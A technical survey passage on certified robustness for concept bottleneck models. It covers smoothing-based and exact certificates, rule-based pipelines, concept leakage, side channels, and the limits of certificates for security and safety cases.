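The percentages attached to these guarantees are not comparable, because different things are random:

| Method | What is random | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact certificate | Nothing | Any r flips at this concept vector |
| Randomised smoothing | The method's own noise | Any r flips of the smoothed classifier's input, unless an unlucky sample gives a false radius |
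| Flip budget with an error model | The concept errors | The share of cases with no more errors than the budget |
| Direct estimation | The concept errors, and the samples used to estimate their effect | The rate of label changes under the chosen error distribution |
| Conformal prediction | The draw of calibration and test inputs | How often the set contains the true label or concepts, on average |

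A certificate of radius 2 still holds for a bird photographed from behind, but the hidden breast and belly may cause more than two errors. An error model fitted to all photographs would probably underestimate that risk. A conformal set with 90% average coverage could also miss the true species much more than 10% of the time for such photographs. Calibrating separately on these photographs would restore the 90% guarantee for that group, if there are enough annotated examples.

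## From a perturbed image to a certified label

A flip budget protects against an attacker only if something limits how many concepts the attacker can flip. Attackers usually change the image, from which the model computes the concepts, so a proof of robustness to these attacks has to start from the image. The first step is to find which concepts a small change to the image could flip, and the second is to check that those flips would not change the label.

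### Smoothing each concept predictor

The first step uses randomised smoothing with Gaussian noise. Make N copies of the photograph, add independent noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, and run the concept predictor on each copy. The majority answer for each concept becomes its smoothed value. If that answer has a vote share of q, no change to the image with a Euclidean length below

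R = σ Φ⁻¹(q)

can alter it. This is the formula that Zhang and colleagues applied to latent vectors. It is simpler here because a concept has only two values, so the runner-up's share is 1 − q.

The radius follows from a bound on the share of votes. If the image changes by a distance ε, a share of q can't fall below Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − ε/σ), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. When ε equals σ, a share of 90% can fall only to 61%, which is still a majority, so the concept keeps its value, but a share of 80% can fall to 44%, so the concept might flip. Certifying a concept requires a share above 84.1% when ε = σ and above 97.7% when ε = 2σ.

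The concept predictor outputs all K concepts at once, so the method can use the same noisy copies for every concept. As in smoothing over concept flips, the vote shares are estimates, so the method splits the error allowance α equally and gives each concept α/K. The chance that at least one bound fails is then at most α, even though the concepts share the same noise, because that chance is at most the sum of the separate chances.

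Splitting α among the concepts reduces the certified radius only slightly. With α = 0.001 and 10,000 copies, a unanimous vote certifies a radius of about 3.2σ for a single concept and 3.0σ for each of 112 concepts. Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues (2022), in *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification*, mention a less conservative split, the Holm correction, which an earlier method used to certify the labels of all the pixels in an image.

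The guarantee covers the smoothed concepts, so the deployed model must also take the vote and pass the resulting 0s and 1s to the label predictor. If a vote is too close to decide a concept's value, the proof must cover both 0 and 1.

These radii are small in everyday terms. In a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels with values from 0 to 1, a change of length 1 spread evenly over the image alters each value by about 0.0026, which is less than one brightness step in an ordinary image file (about 0.0039).

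### From weak concepts to the label

A concept is weak if its certified radius is smaller than ε, the size of the image perturbation that the certificate must cover. Only weak concepts can change value under such a perturbation, so the label can't change if the number of weak concepts is at most the label predictor's certified radius at the smoothed concept vector.

Counting the weak concepts ignores which concepts they are. In the six-concept example, the predicted class leads by 3.2 and the flip budget is one. Suppose the only weak concepts are the three whose flips reduce the lead by 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5. Counting cannot certify the label, because three weak concepts exceed the budget of one. But flipping all three reduces the lead by only 2.0, to 1.2, so the label does not change.

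For a linear label predictor, the general check adds up the positive d_j values of the weak concepts (how much each flip reduces the lead) and compares the total with the lead over each rival. Of the 64 possible sets of weak concepts in the example, counting certifies the label for 7, and this check certifies it for 40.

Other label predictors benefit too. If 20 of 112 concepts are weak, there are only about a million combinations to try, which takes about a second at a million combinations per second.

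This two-step proof also protects part of the explanation, because an attacker within the limit can't change any concept that isn't weak. A certificate for the label alone would not rule out attacks like those of Sinha and colleagues, which erased concepts while keeping the label.

### One image has to flip them all

Even the list of weak concepts can exaggerate the danger. A concept is weak if the proof can't rule out a small change to the image that flips it, but the change that flips "striped chest" may be different from the one that flips "white throat". An attacker has to choose one altered image, while checking the concepts separately in effect allows a different one for each.

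Collective certificates take the shared image into account. Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues (2021), in *Collective Robustness Certificates*, developed one for labelling all the nodes of a network, such as scientific papers linked by citations. Each prediction depends only on nearby nodes, so an attacker who wants to change many predictions has to spread a limited number of changes over the network. On the Citeseer dataset, the collective certificate raised the average number of certifiable feature changes from 7 to 351.

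Concept predictors don't automatically get these gains. With ordinary Gaussian smoothing, a concept's certificate depends only on the size of the perturbation. A perturbation of size ε exceeds the radius of every concept whose certified radius is below ε, so the proof has to allow all of those concepts to flip together. *Localized Randomized Smoothing* makes the general point that if every certificate is only a radius around the same input, the collective bound equals the count from certifying each prediction separately.

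A better bound requires knowing which parts of the image each concept prediction depends on. Suppose a beak concept and a tail concept each have a radius of 0.4 and depend on separate parts of the photograph. Flipping both takes a change of length at least √(0.4² + 0.4²), or about 0.57. An attacker limited to 0.5 might flip either one, but not both.

Most networks don't divide the image so neatly. Localised smoothing is for outputs that depend mostly, but not entirely, on one region. It adds little noise to the region that matters and more noise elsewhere, using a different pattern for each output. The certificate for output n then covers every altered image x′ with

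Σ_d w_d (x′_d − x_d)² < η

where w_d is large for pixels that received little noise and η measures the output's overall robustness. An optimisation program finds the division of the attacker's budget that could change the most outputs. For a linear label predictor, the program could minimise the lead over a rival instead, since each flip subtracts a fixed amount.

When used to label pixels and network nodes, this approach gave higher accuracy and stronger certificates than existing methods. It would take more computation for concepts, because concepts with different noise patterns could no longer all share the same noisy copies. It also requires each concept predictor to rely on the right part of the image. The model that Saralajew and colleagues examined used the bird's head to predict concepts about the wings and tail, so an attacker might flip many of those predictions by changing only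 the head.

Center smoothing, which Schuchardt and colleagues also mention, bounds how far a whole output vector can move. If distance is the number of changed predictions, this directly bounds the number of concept flips, without requiring separate image regions.

### Guarantees for a set of labels

*MultiGuard* (Jia, Qu and Gong, 2022) derives a joint guarantee for multi-label classifiers directly from the votes. The base classifier predicts k′ labels for each noisy copy of the image, and the smoothed classifier returns the k labels predicted most often. *MultiGuard* guarantees that at least e labels from a chosen set, such as the true labels, stay among those k for any perturbation of length at most R.

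Suppose the base classifier predicts one label per copy, and two true labels each get 30% of the votes. With R = σ, a change could reduce either label's share to 6.4%. But their combined share of 60% can't fall below 22.8%, so at least one of them keeps 11.4% or more. That share may be enough to keep the label among the top k when 6.4% would not be.

On VOC 2007, a collection of photographs with 20 kinds of object, the smoothed classifier returned three labels per image. For image changes of length up to 0.5, MultiGuard guaranteed that an average of 66.4% of an image's true labels would remain among the three. An earlier method that certifies each label separately guaranteed 51.6%. Without the joint bounds, MultiGuard guaranteed only 48.8%, so the joint bounds account for its whole improvement over the earlier method.

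A result like this gives a flip budget. If a model always reports k concepts as present and at least e of them are guaranteed to stay on the list, at most k − e can drop out and the same number can replace them, for a total of at most 2(k − e) flips. With 22 concepts reported and 20 guaranteed to stay, the label predictor has to tolerate four flips. The drawback is that the model must report the same number of concepts for every bird.

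### Rules over uncertain concepts

The two-step proof can also use probabilities instead of hard concepts. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2020) developed such a version in *End-to-end Robustness for Sensing-Reasoning Machine Learning Pipelines*. In their design, neural networks called sensors estimate the probability of statements such as "this is an ape", and a reasoning component combines the estimates using rules such as "every gorilla is an ape".

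The first step bounds each sensor. If its average output over the noisy copies is p, then after a change of length ε the average stays between

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ε/σ).

When ε = σ, a probability of 0.90 stays between 0.61 and 0.99. The second step finds the lowest and highest answers the reasoning component could give when every sensor stays within its interval. The same approach would work for a label predictor that takes soft concepts as input, where counting flipped concepts misses errors too small to flip one. If the label predictor is linear, the worst case sets each concept score to the end of its interval that is worse for the predicted class.

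The reasoning component is usually a Markov logic network, which attaches a weight to each rule. Each assignment of true or false to the statements gets a score of e raised to the sum of the weights that apply to it. A sensor that gives its statement probability p adds log(p/(1 − p)) to that sum when the statement is true, so without any rules the network returns p. The probability of an answer is Z₁/Z₂, where Z₁ is the sum of the scores of the assignments in which the answer is true and Z₂ is the sum of all the scores.

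Computing these sums is #P-complete in general, which puts it among the hardest counting problems. Yang and colleagues prove that checking robustness is at least as hard. If the rules are simple enough to compute the sums, the largest possible Z₁ and the smallest possible Z₂ give an upper bound on the answer. This bound is loose because the two extremes may occur at different sensor values. To tighten it, Yang and colleagues add the same adjustable penalty to the logarithms of both sums. The penalty cancels whenever both sums use the same sensor values, and they search for the penalty that gives the best bound.

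The paper describes a faster procedure for Bayesian networks shaped like binary trees as exact, but the procedure contains a mistake. For example, suppose a statement is true when exactly one of two others is true, and each of those two has a probability between 0.3 and 0.7. The procedure gives the statement a maximum probability of 0.5, reached when both probabilities are 0.5, but probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7 give 0.58. Checking all four combinations of endpoints fixes this, because the maximum and minimum always occur at one of them. The mistake doesn't affect the experiments, which used Markov logic networks.

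### The primate experiment

Yang and colleagues tested the pipeline on 18 kinds of primate from ImageNet, with seven broader groups such as "ape" and "monkey". There was one sensor for each of the 25 categories. The rules stated which categories contain others and which exclude each other. The table shows the share of predictions certified as correct at σ = 0.25:

| Length of change | Sensors attacked | With rules | Without rules |
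|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 10% | 85.0% | 53.1% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 60.3% | 52.4% |
| 0.50 | 10% | 76.2% | 20.2% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 34.2% | 20.0% |

The attacker here affects only a random share of the sensors, and the others receive the original image. In a concept bottleneck model, every concept prediction comes from the same altered image, which allows the attack propagation that Chen and Zhao observed on traffic signs. The table therefore doesn't give an end-to-end guarantee for such a model.

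The comparison may also favour the rules. The right-hand column hardly changes with the number of sensors under attack, which suggests that the model without rules was under attack in every measurement. A tenth of the predictions with rules were certified but wrong. In the first row, for example, 95.0% could not change, but only 85.0% were also correct.

In a second experiment, on extracting share prices from news articles, the attack did affect every sensor, but it lowered their confidence directly instead of altering the text. When confidence fell by 0.5, the pipeline certified all its predictions as correct with rules and 94.7% without them. When confidence fell by 0.9, it certified 58.8% with rules and 38.4% without them.

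### Smoothing the whole pipeline

*CARE* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) avoids the problem of partial attacks by smoothing the whole pipeline at once. Each noisy copy of the image goes through all the sensors and the reasoning component, and the most common final label becomes the prediction. The Gaussian radius applies directly to this label, so the guarantee covers a change that reaches every sensor. Exact reasoning would be too slow to repeat for thousands of copies, so CARE trains a graph neural network to approximate the Markov logic network.

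For AwA2, the animal photographs, CARE used one main sensor for the 50 species, 85 for attributes such as "furry" and 28 for broader groups, with 1,590 rules. If every sensor is a separate network, the 10,000 copies behind each certificate take more than a million network runs. The certified accuracies at the radii highlighted in the paper's introduction were:

| Task | Radius | CARE | Best alternative |
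|---|---|---|---|
| AwA2 animals | length 2.0 | 61.8% | 36.0% |
| Five-letter words | length 0.5 | 73.6% | 24.8% |
| German traffic signs | length 0.4 | 84.4% | 83.3% |
| Malicious PDF files | 7 features | 54.5% | 53.8% |

For the PDF files, the introduction compares CARE's 54.5% with 22.6%, but a model that learned to predict the same extra attributes and used no rules reached 53.8%. Nearly all of the gain at that radius therefore came from the extra training signals rather than the reasoning.

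The large gain on words fits the theory of error-correcting codes. The dataset has only 50 words, and any three letters of a word identify it. Two words therefore share at most two letters in the same positions and differ in at least three. If one letter is misread, the result still matches the correct word in more positions than it matches any other.

More attributes also helped on AwA2. At a radius of 2.0, certified accuracy was 22.8% for ordinary smoothing, 29.2% for CARE with ten randomly chosen knowledge sensors and 57.8% for CARE with 70. With ten sensors, CARE was still below the best alternative, which reached 36.0%.

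CARE's main sensor predicts the species directly from the image, so CARE is not a concept bottleneck model. Its certificate covers only the label, so an attack could change the predicted attributes. Smoothing an ordinary concept bottleneck model in the same way would avoid splitting the confidence level over K concepts, but the concepts that the user reads would have no guarantee.

### Certified sets under attack

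Attacks on the image break the guarantee of ordinary conformal prediction. *COLEP* (Kang, Gürel and colleagues, 2024) restores it by combining smoothing, rules and conformal sets. As in CARE, a main model predicts the class and other models predict concepts. The reasoning component is a probabilistic circuit, which computes its answer exactly.

In their example, an attack makes a speed-limit sign look like a stop sign with probability 0.9, while the octagon detector correctly reports a probability of 0. The rule "stop signs are octagons" has weight w and changes the probability of a stop sign to

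0.9 / (0.1eʷ + 0.9).

At w = 1.5, the weight used in the experiments, this is 0.67, so the rule weakens the wrong answer but doesn't overturn it. Overturning it would take a weight above about 2.2 or support from other rules.

COLEP applies this calculation to intervals. If smoothing limits "stop sign" to between 0.80 and 0.95 and "octagon" to between 0.10 and 0.30, the corrected probability at w = 1.5 lies between 0.55 and 0.90. The two lower ends give the lowest value and the two upper ends give the highest, so COLEP doesn't need to search all combinations.

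Kang and colleagues then use the intervals in two ways. They can calibrate with the worst score each calibration example could have under attack. This raises the threshold, so the sets grow but keep the promised coverage for any change up to the chosen length. Or they can leave the sets as they are and calculate how far coverage could fall.

COLEP was tested on traffic signs, CIFAR-10 and AwA2 with a target coverage of 90%. For changes of length 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5, its guaranteed coverage was higher than that of an earlier smoothing method without rules, and the advantage was largest at 0.5. Under an actual attack of length 0.25, coverage fell below 90% for ordinary conformal prediction but not for COLEP. Like other conformal guarantees, COLEP's holds on average over images.

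### Verification without noise

*A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification* (Manginas, Manginas and colleagues, 2025) presents a more recent method that needs neither noise nor voting. It first converts the rules into a circuit that contains only addition, subtraction and multiplication, a step known as knowledge compilation. It then attaches the circuit to the neural networks, so the whole system becomes one calculation. A standard verification tool starts with a range for every pixel and computes a range for each intermediate value, up to the final probability. The guarantee is deterministic and applies to the original model.

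Exact bounds would be much harder to compute. The highest and lowest answers always occur when every network output is at one end of its range, but n outputs have 2ⁿ such combinations. Manginas and colleagues show that the full problem, starting from uncompiled rules, is NP^#P-hard. Roughly, it combines a hard search with a hard counting problem at each step.

Working with ranges is fast but loses information about how values depend on each other. In a driving example, the car must brake for a red light or a car in front, and it must always either brake or accelerate. On a clear road, the probability of obeying both rules is the probability of braking plus that of accelerating, which is always 1. But if braking has a range of 0.6 to 0.9 and accelerating has a range of 0.1 to 0.4, adding the ranges gives 0.7 to 1.3.

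The method certified 76.7% of sums of five handwritten digits when each pixel could change by up to 0.001, slightly fewer than the 78.3% certified by exact calculation through the circuit. When each pixel could change by up to 0.01, exact calculation did not finish a single five-digit case in 72 hours.

The driving experiment used 3,143 frames from real dashcam videos. The two networks were 97.2% and 96.3% accurate, and each check took about 0.09 seconds:

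| Largest change per pixel value | Frames certified |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.8% |
| 0.0001 | 82.6% |
| 0.0005 | 6.2% |
| 0.001 | 0% |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, even the largest of these changes is about a quarter of one brightness step. Some certificates may be missing only because the ranges are too wide. Gaussian smoothing with a radius of 0.25 would cover a change of 0.0005 to every value in a frame, but it would certify a smoothed version of the networks rather than the networks themselves. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) describes the general problem that guarantees for neural networks often depend on simplified assumptions or heavy computation.

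Manginas and colleagues expect certified training, which keeps a network's ranges narrow, to allow much larger changes. The method would also suit a concept bottleneck model with soft concepts. A linear label predictor is one more layer, so the tool could compute ranges from the pixels through the concept scores to the label. It would give the range of every concept score and show whether the label can change.

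## What a concept-flip certificate leaves out

A concept-flip certificate covers a limited number of flips to the concepts the model predicted. The label may already be wrong before any flips, and changes that don't count as flips can also alter it.

### A wrong label can have a large radius

Suppose two bird species differ in nine concepts, no other species differs from either in fewer, and the label predictor picks the class with the nearest description. An attacker alters a photograph of one species until the concept predictor outputs the exact description of the other. The label is then wrong, but flipping any four concepts cannot change it. A typical photograph of the other species has the same concept vector and radius, so the certificate is the same for both photographs.

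Cullen and colleagues state as a theorem that a certificate doesn't show whether someone has attacked the input. Attacked inputs may tend to have smaller radii because they often lie near a boundary between classes, but Cullen and colleagues call this only a heuristic. It fails when an attacker copies a whole class description.

Certified accuracy on a test set excludes certificates for wrong labels because it counts only correct predictions. When the model is in use, nobody knows which certificates are for wrong labels.

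### Small shifts in concept scores

Zhang and colleagues attacked concept scores with APGD, a standard method that repeatedly shifts the scores in whatever direction most increases the classifier's error. These were the scores inside the bird image generator, so the attack reached both classifiers through a redrawn picture. Accuracy here means agreement with the shared reference label:

| Attack strength | Standard | Standard, smoothed | Bottleneck | Bottleneck, smoothed |
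|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 100% | 88.5% | 100% | 82.5% |
| 0.01 | 72% | 80.5% | 60.5% | 71% |
| 0.03 | 44% | 58.5% | 41% | 55.5% |

If the strength limits how far each score can move, as it usually does, then at a strength of 0.03 a concept can flip only if its "present" and "absent" scores start within 0.06 of each other. Much of the damage therefore probably happened without any flips, although the published results don't include a count of flips.

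Smoothing raised the bottleneck model's accuracy under the stronger attack by 14.5 percentage points but lowered its accuracy on unaltered pictures by 17.5 points. The gain under attack was measured but isn't guaranteed, because the proof covers exact swaps of the two scores and not small shifts.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a bottleneck gives attackers a new way to attack a model. Their evidence is indirect, because for both models the attack changed the generator's scores, not the bottleneck model's own. When they attacked the generator's latent vector instead, the bottleneck model was more accurate than the standard network (23.5% against 8% at strength 0.03).

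Rounding the concepts would block small shifts that don't cross the threshold, but some models depend heavily on the extra information that rounding discards.

### Concept values that carry more than their names

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that the usual training doesn't create a real bottleneck, because it trains each value to predict its concept but doesn't prevent the value from carrying other information.

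For example, a model could learn to give "striped chest" a score of 0.95 for one sparrow species and 0.85 for another with equally clear stripes. Both scores count as "present", but the label predictor could use the difference to tell the species apart. A fall from 0.95 to 0.85 would then change the label without using any of the flip budget.

One experiment used MPI3D, a set of images of objects on a robot arm. The label was the object's shape, and the concepts were other properties, such as its colour. A soft concept bottleneck model predicted the shape with 99.9% accuracy, while two models that pass on only hard concepts both reached 24.2%. All three predicted the concepts perfectly, so most of the soft model's accuracy came from information that the concept names don't describe. The gap was much smaller on CUB, where the soft model reached 77.6% and the other two reached 75.5% and 73.5%.

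Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, distinguishes two kinds of leakage. A concept value can carry more information about another concept than the true value does, or more information about the label. The second kind, task leakage, means that

I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)

where Ĉᵢ is the value the model computes for concept i, Cᵢ is the true value, Y is the label and I is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. In jointly trained models, *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) found more task leakage in poorly predicted concepts than in well predicted ones. The concepts most likely to be wrong may therefore also carry the most hidden information.

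To reduce leakage, Almudévar and colleagues add a training penalty that pulls each value towards a fixed target, 3 if the concept is present and −3 if absent. With a strong penalty, measured leakage on MPI3D fell to zero and accuracy to 24.9%. On CUB, accuracy fell from 77.6% to 73.5%, but some leakage remained.

Espinosa Zarlenga objects that some leakage is necessary when the list of concepts is incomplete. If "scales" is not on the list, a model can hardly recognise reptiles unless it gets that information some other way. The proposed compromise is to allow leakage but train the model to give the right label when a user sets every concept correctly. This may keep interventions useful, but a flip budget still wouldn't limit how the leaked information affects the label.

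### Swapping concept predictors between models

One way to detect leakage is to combine parts of different models. In *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) trained five models separately and paired each concept predictor with the label predictors of the other four. If all the models encode "striped chest" in the same way, the swaps should barely affect accuracy.

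On CUB, accuracy fell only from 70.7% to 70.2% for models jointly trained with λ, the weight on concept errors, set to 1. But on simple images of coloured shapes, with ten concepts, five classes and λ set to 0.01, label accuracy fell from 99.6% with the original pairs to 20.5% after swapping, about the same as guessing.

Even after rounding, the concept predictions of the models with weak concept training matched the true concepts only 51.6% of the time, so nearly five of the ten concepts were wrong on average. A flip certificate for such a model can be mathematically valid even though the value labelled "red" doesn't reliably indicate whether the shape is red. Even when every concept was correct, the label predictors were right only 23.3% of the time.

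Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez reduced the leakage by training one concept predictor together with five label predictors and hiding a random fifth of the concepts from each label predictor at every step. At λ = 0.1, this raised accuracy after swapping from 26.1% to 48.6%. Raising λ to 1 instead worked better, giving 100% accuracy before and after the swap.

Passing the swap test doesn't prove that the models learned the right concepts, because separately trained models can learn the same shortcut. If wings always appear against a blue background in the training images, every model may use the background to predict wings, and their parts will still be interchangeable.

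Comparing models can also reveal doubtful concept predictions for a single photograph. For one groove-billed ani, the five CUB concept predictors gave probabilities of 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99 for grey legs. Their probabilities for an all-purpose bill varied in the same pattern, so both concepts could be wrong together and a budget of one flip could be too small. The model misclassified the bird as a shiny cowbird.

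### Side channels

Some models, such as the hybrid version of the post-hoc model, have a side channel that carries information from the image to the label predictor without passing through the concepts. A flip certificate for such a model assumes the side channel stays fixed, but a change to the image could alter both the side channel and the concepts.

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out that a model with a side channel can come to ignore its concepts, so that changing them has no effect. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, describe an extreme case in which a single extra number encodes the class. If a model ignored all of its 112 concepts, every prediction would have a certified radius of 112, which would be correct but useless.

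To measure how much the label depends on the side channel, Debot and Marra replace the side channel with values unrelated to the image and count how often the label stays the same. They also propose a training penalty for this dependence. A good score on ordinary images doesn't prove that the label would stay the same under an attack on the side channel. If a designer leaves the side channel switched off, the concept certificate applies to the whole model.

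Linear label predictors are the easiest to certify, but they can increase the need for a side channel. Suppose the right label depends on whether exactly one of two concepts is present. The two concepts determine the label, but no linear function of them can express the rule, so training encourages the model to use the side channel.

Leakage scores can miss this problem. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage in four kinds of concept model. One scored almost zero because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts.

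### Missing attributes and impossible combinations

If two species differ only in leg colour and the vocabulary has no concept for it, they have the same class description. A label predictor that uses only hard concepts must then give typical birds of both species the same label, so it misclassifies those of at least one species, however large the certified radius is. When Espinosa Zarlenga varied the number of CUB concepts, small vocabularies harmed models that limit leakage, such as independently trained ones, more than other models.

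The vocabulary also determines how many of the altered vectors that a certificate covers describe impossible combinations, such as a wing with no colour. In *Applying Concept-Based Models for Enhanced Safety Argumentation* (Costa de Araujo, Balu and colleagues, 2024), 43 concepts describe the main colour, border colour, shape, number and symbol of German traffic signs. Main colour and shape have four values each, which gives eight binary concepts. A certificate of radius 2 on these eight concepts covers 36 altered vectors, but only six of them describe possible signs.

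Counting misread attributes instead of single flips avoids this. In *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks*, Kulkarni, Yan and colleagues (2025) similarly change whole attributes. They swap the highest score in a group with the desired value's score, so hair changes from black to blonde without passing through "both" or "neither".

### When the picture doesn't match the flip

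Zhang and colleagues flip concepts in an image generator using a method from Kulkarni and colleagues, whose summary comparison found that it succeeded in 47.3% of attempted concept changes, compared with 25.6% for an earlier method. The rate may differ for the birds, but it shows that a flipped concept score doesn't guarantee a changed picture.

If the generator flips "white throat" to absent but still draws a white throat, an unchanged label is no evidence of robustness to a missing white throat. The generator may also change something else, such as the shape of the beak, which may change the label. Zhang and colleagues count every swapped pair of scores as one flip, whatever the new picture shows.

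The generator's concept vector can also include learned numbers for features that the named concepts leave out. Kulkarni and colleagues use 40 of these numbers and keep them fixed during a flip, which may help keep the label the same. Zhang and colleagues describe a vector with only two scores per concept, so it is unclear whether their version includes these extra numbers.

A separate concept classifier or a group of people could measure how often the intended attribute changed in the redrawn pictures. A second method from Kulkarni and colleagues searches for a small change to the generator's internal features that produces the desired concept prediction. Its success rate was only slightly higher, at 51.1%.

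### Gradual changes in size, shape and style

Flips describe attributes that change by degrees poorly. A bird can grow larger without any flip until the model switches from "small" to "medium", when two concepts flip at once. In *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026) certify robustness to gradual changes for models such as CLIP. These models turn an image and a text prompt for each class into vectors of length 1, then choose the class whose vector is most similar to the image's.

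Two prompts define the change, for instance "a photo of a gyoza" and "a photo of triangular gyoza". Their vectors span a plane. The method splits the image vector into a part inside this plane and a part perpendicular to it, then rotates the first part towards the second prompt:

γ(φ) = r (cos φ e₁ + sin φ e₂) + z⊥

Here e₁ and e₂ are perpendicular directions in the plane, r is the length of the part inside it, φ is the angle, and z⊥ is the perpendicular part, which stays the same. The predicted class's lead over a rival is then

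A cos φ + B sin φ + C

where A, B and C are constants that depend on the image, the prompts and the two classes. The label can change only where a lead is zero. Solving this equation for every pair of classes therefore gives the exact intervals in which the label stays the same, without any sampling.

Suppose A = 0.04, B = −0.03 and C = −0.01, and the image starts at an angle of 0. The label's lead over this rival starts at 0.03 and falls to zero at 41.6 degrees, so the rival cannot overtake it before that angle. In one example from the paper, an image of gyoza keeps its label for the first 77% of the way to "triangular" and is then classified as a samosa.

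Yang and colleagues assume that the two prompts differ only in the intended attribute, so they keep the rest of the wording identical. If the second prompt also mentioned a plate, the rotation would mix a change of shape with a change of scene. They also assume that similarity to the prompt measures how triangular the food looks, and that images and texts with the same meaning have nearby vectors.

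The last assumption can be relaxed to let matching vectors be up to δ apart, but the lead must then stay above δ times the distance between the two classes' text vectors. With δ = 0.02 and a distance of 0.5, the safe angle in the example shrinks from 41.6 to 29.6 degrees. Yang and colleagues tried a range of values for δ but did not measure the mismatch for real images.

They compared the certified intervals with sequences of real images. For colour changes in texture photographs, the share of the range in which the label stayed the same differed by an average of 21.3 percentage points from the share along a path fitted to the images. For viewpoint changes in aircraft photographs, the difference was 26.8 points. An earlier method that moves in a straight line between two images did worse, at 29.9 and 31.9 points. The certificate is exact for the rotation, but the rotation can roughly approximate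 the real change rather than match it closely.

The same calculation would work for a post-hoc concept bottleneck model built on CLIP if its label predictor is linear. The concept and class scores are then both linear functions of the image vector, so each lead has the same form.

### Certificates and security

Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates may currently provide more "security theater" than security. People who take the word "guarantee" to mean that a model is safe from attack may neglect other defences. A proof that covers three concept flips doesn't protect against an attacker who can flip ten, alter a side channel or corrupt the training data.

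Certificates can help attackers, because the radius shows how much they must change before an attack can succeed. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. In their view, a missing certificate is the only reliable information to act on. A bird-identification service could send photographs without certificates to an expert, although some would be false alarms if the certification method is incomplete.

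Cullen and colleagues accept that partial protection is better than none, but think misplaced confidence is likely to undo the benefit. They do not test how people interpret certificates, so this concern is plausible but lacks direct evidence. It is clearer that a radius needs context. A radius of 2 is the largest that two species can both have if they differ in five concepts, but it is small if they differ in 20.

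### Comparing models and arguing for safety

Zhang and colleagues use smoothing mainly to compare models, which avoids some of these problems because two models can be compared on the same test even if it doesn't closely resemble real errors. The ranking of models may still depend on the amount of noise, and the sampling cap can hide differences. For hard concepts and linear label predictors, exact radii on the same photographs would give a cleaner comparison. Cullen and colleagues also mention ranking individual inputs by risk, but they don't consider the ranking a guarantee.

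Certificates could also support a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Costa de Araujo and colleagues develop a safety case for a car that recognises roadwork signs and prompts the driver to take over. Concepts help close what they call the semantic gap, the difference between what people intend a system to do and what its written specification requires. The specification can require a white, triangular sign with a construction symbol instead of only a "roadwork sign".

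Their label predictor is trained on concepts rounded to 0 or 1, so the safety case could include a flip certificate. The certificate could prove, for example, that a roadwork sign keeps its label if the model misreads the main colour. It could not prove the same for the symbol, because other triangular warning signs differ only in that attribute. If the model misreads the symbol, the concepts may exactly describe another sign. The safety case would therefore need separate evidence of how often the model misreads symbols, including at night and in rain, and how often it misreads several attributes at once.
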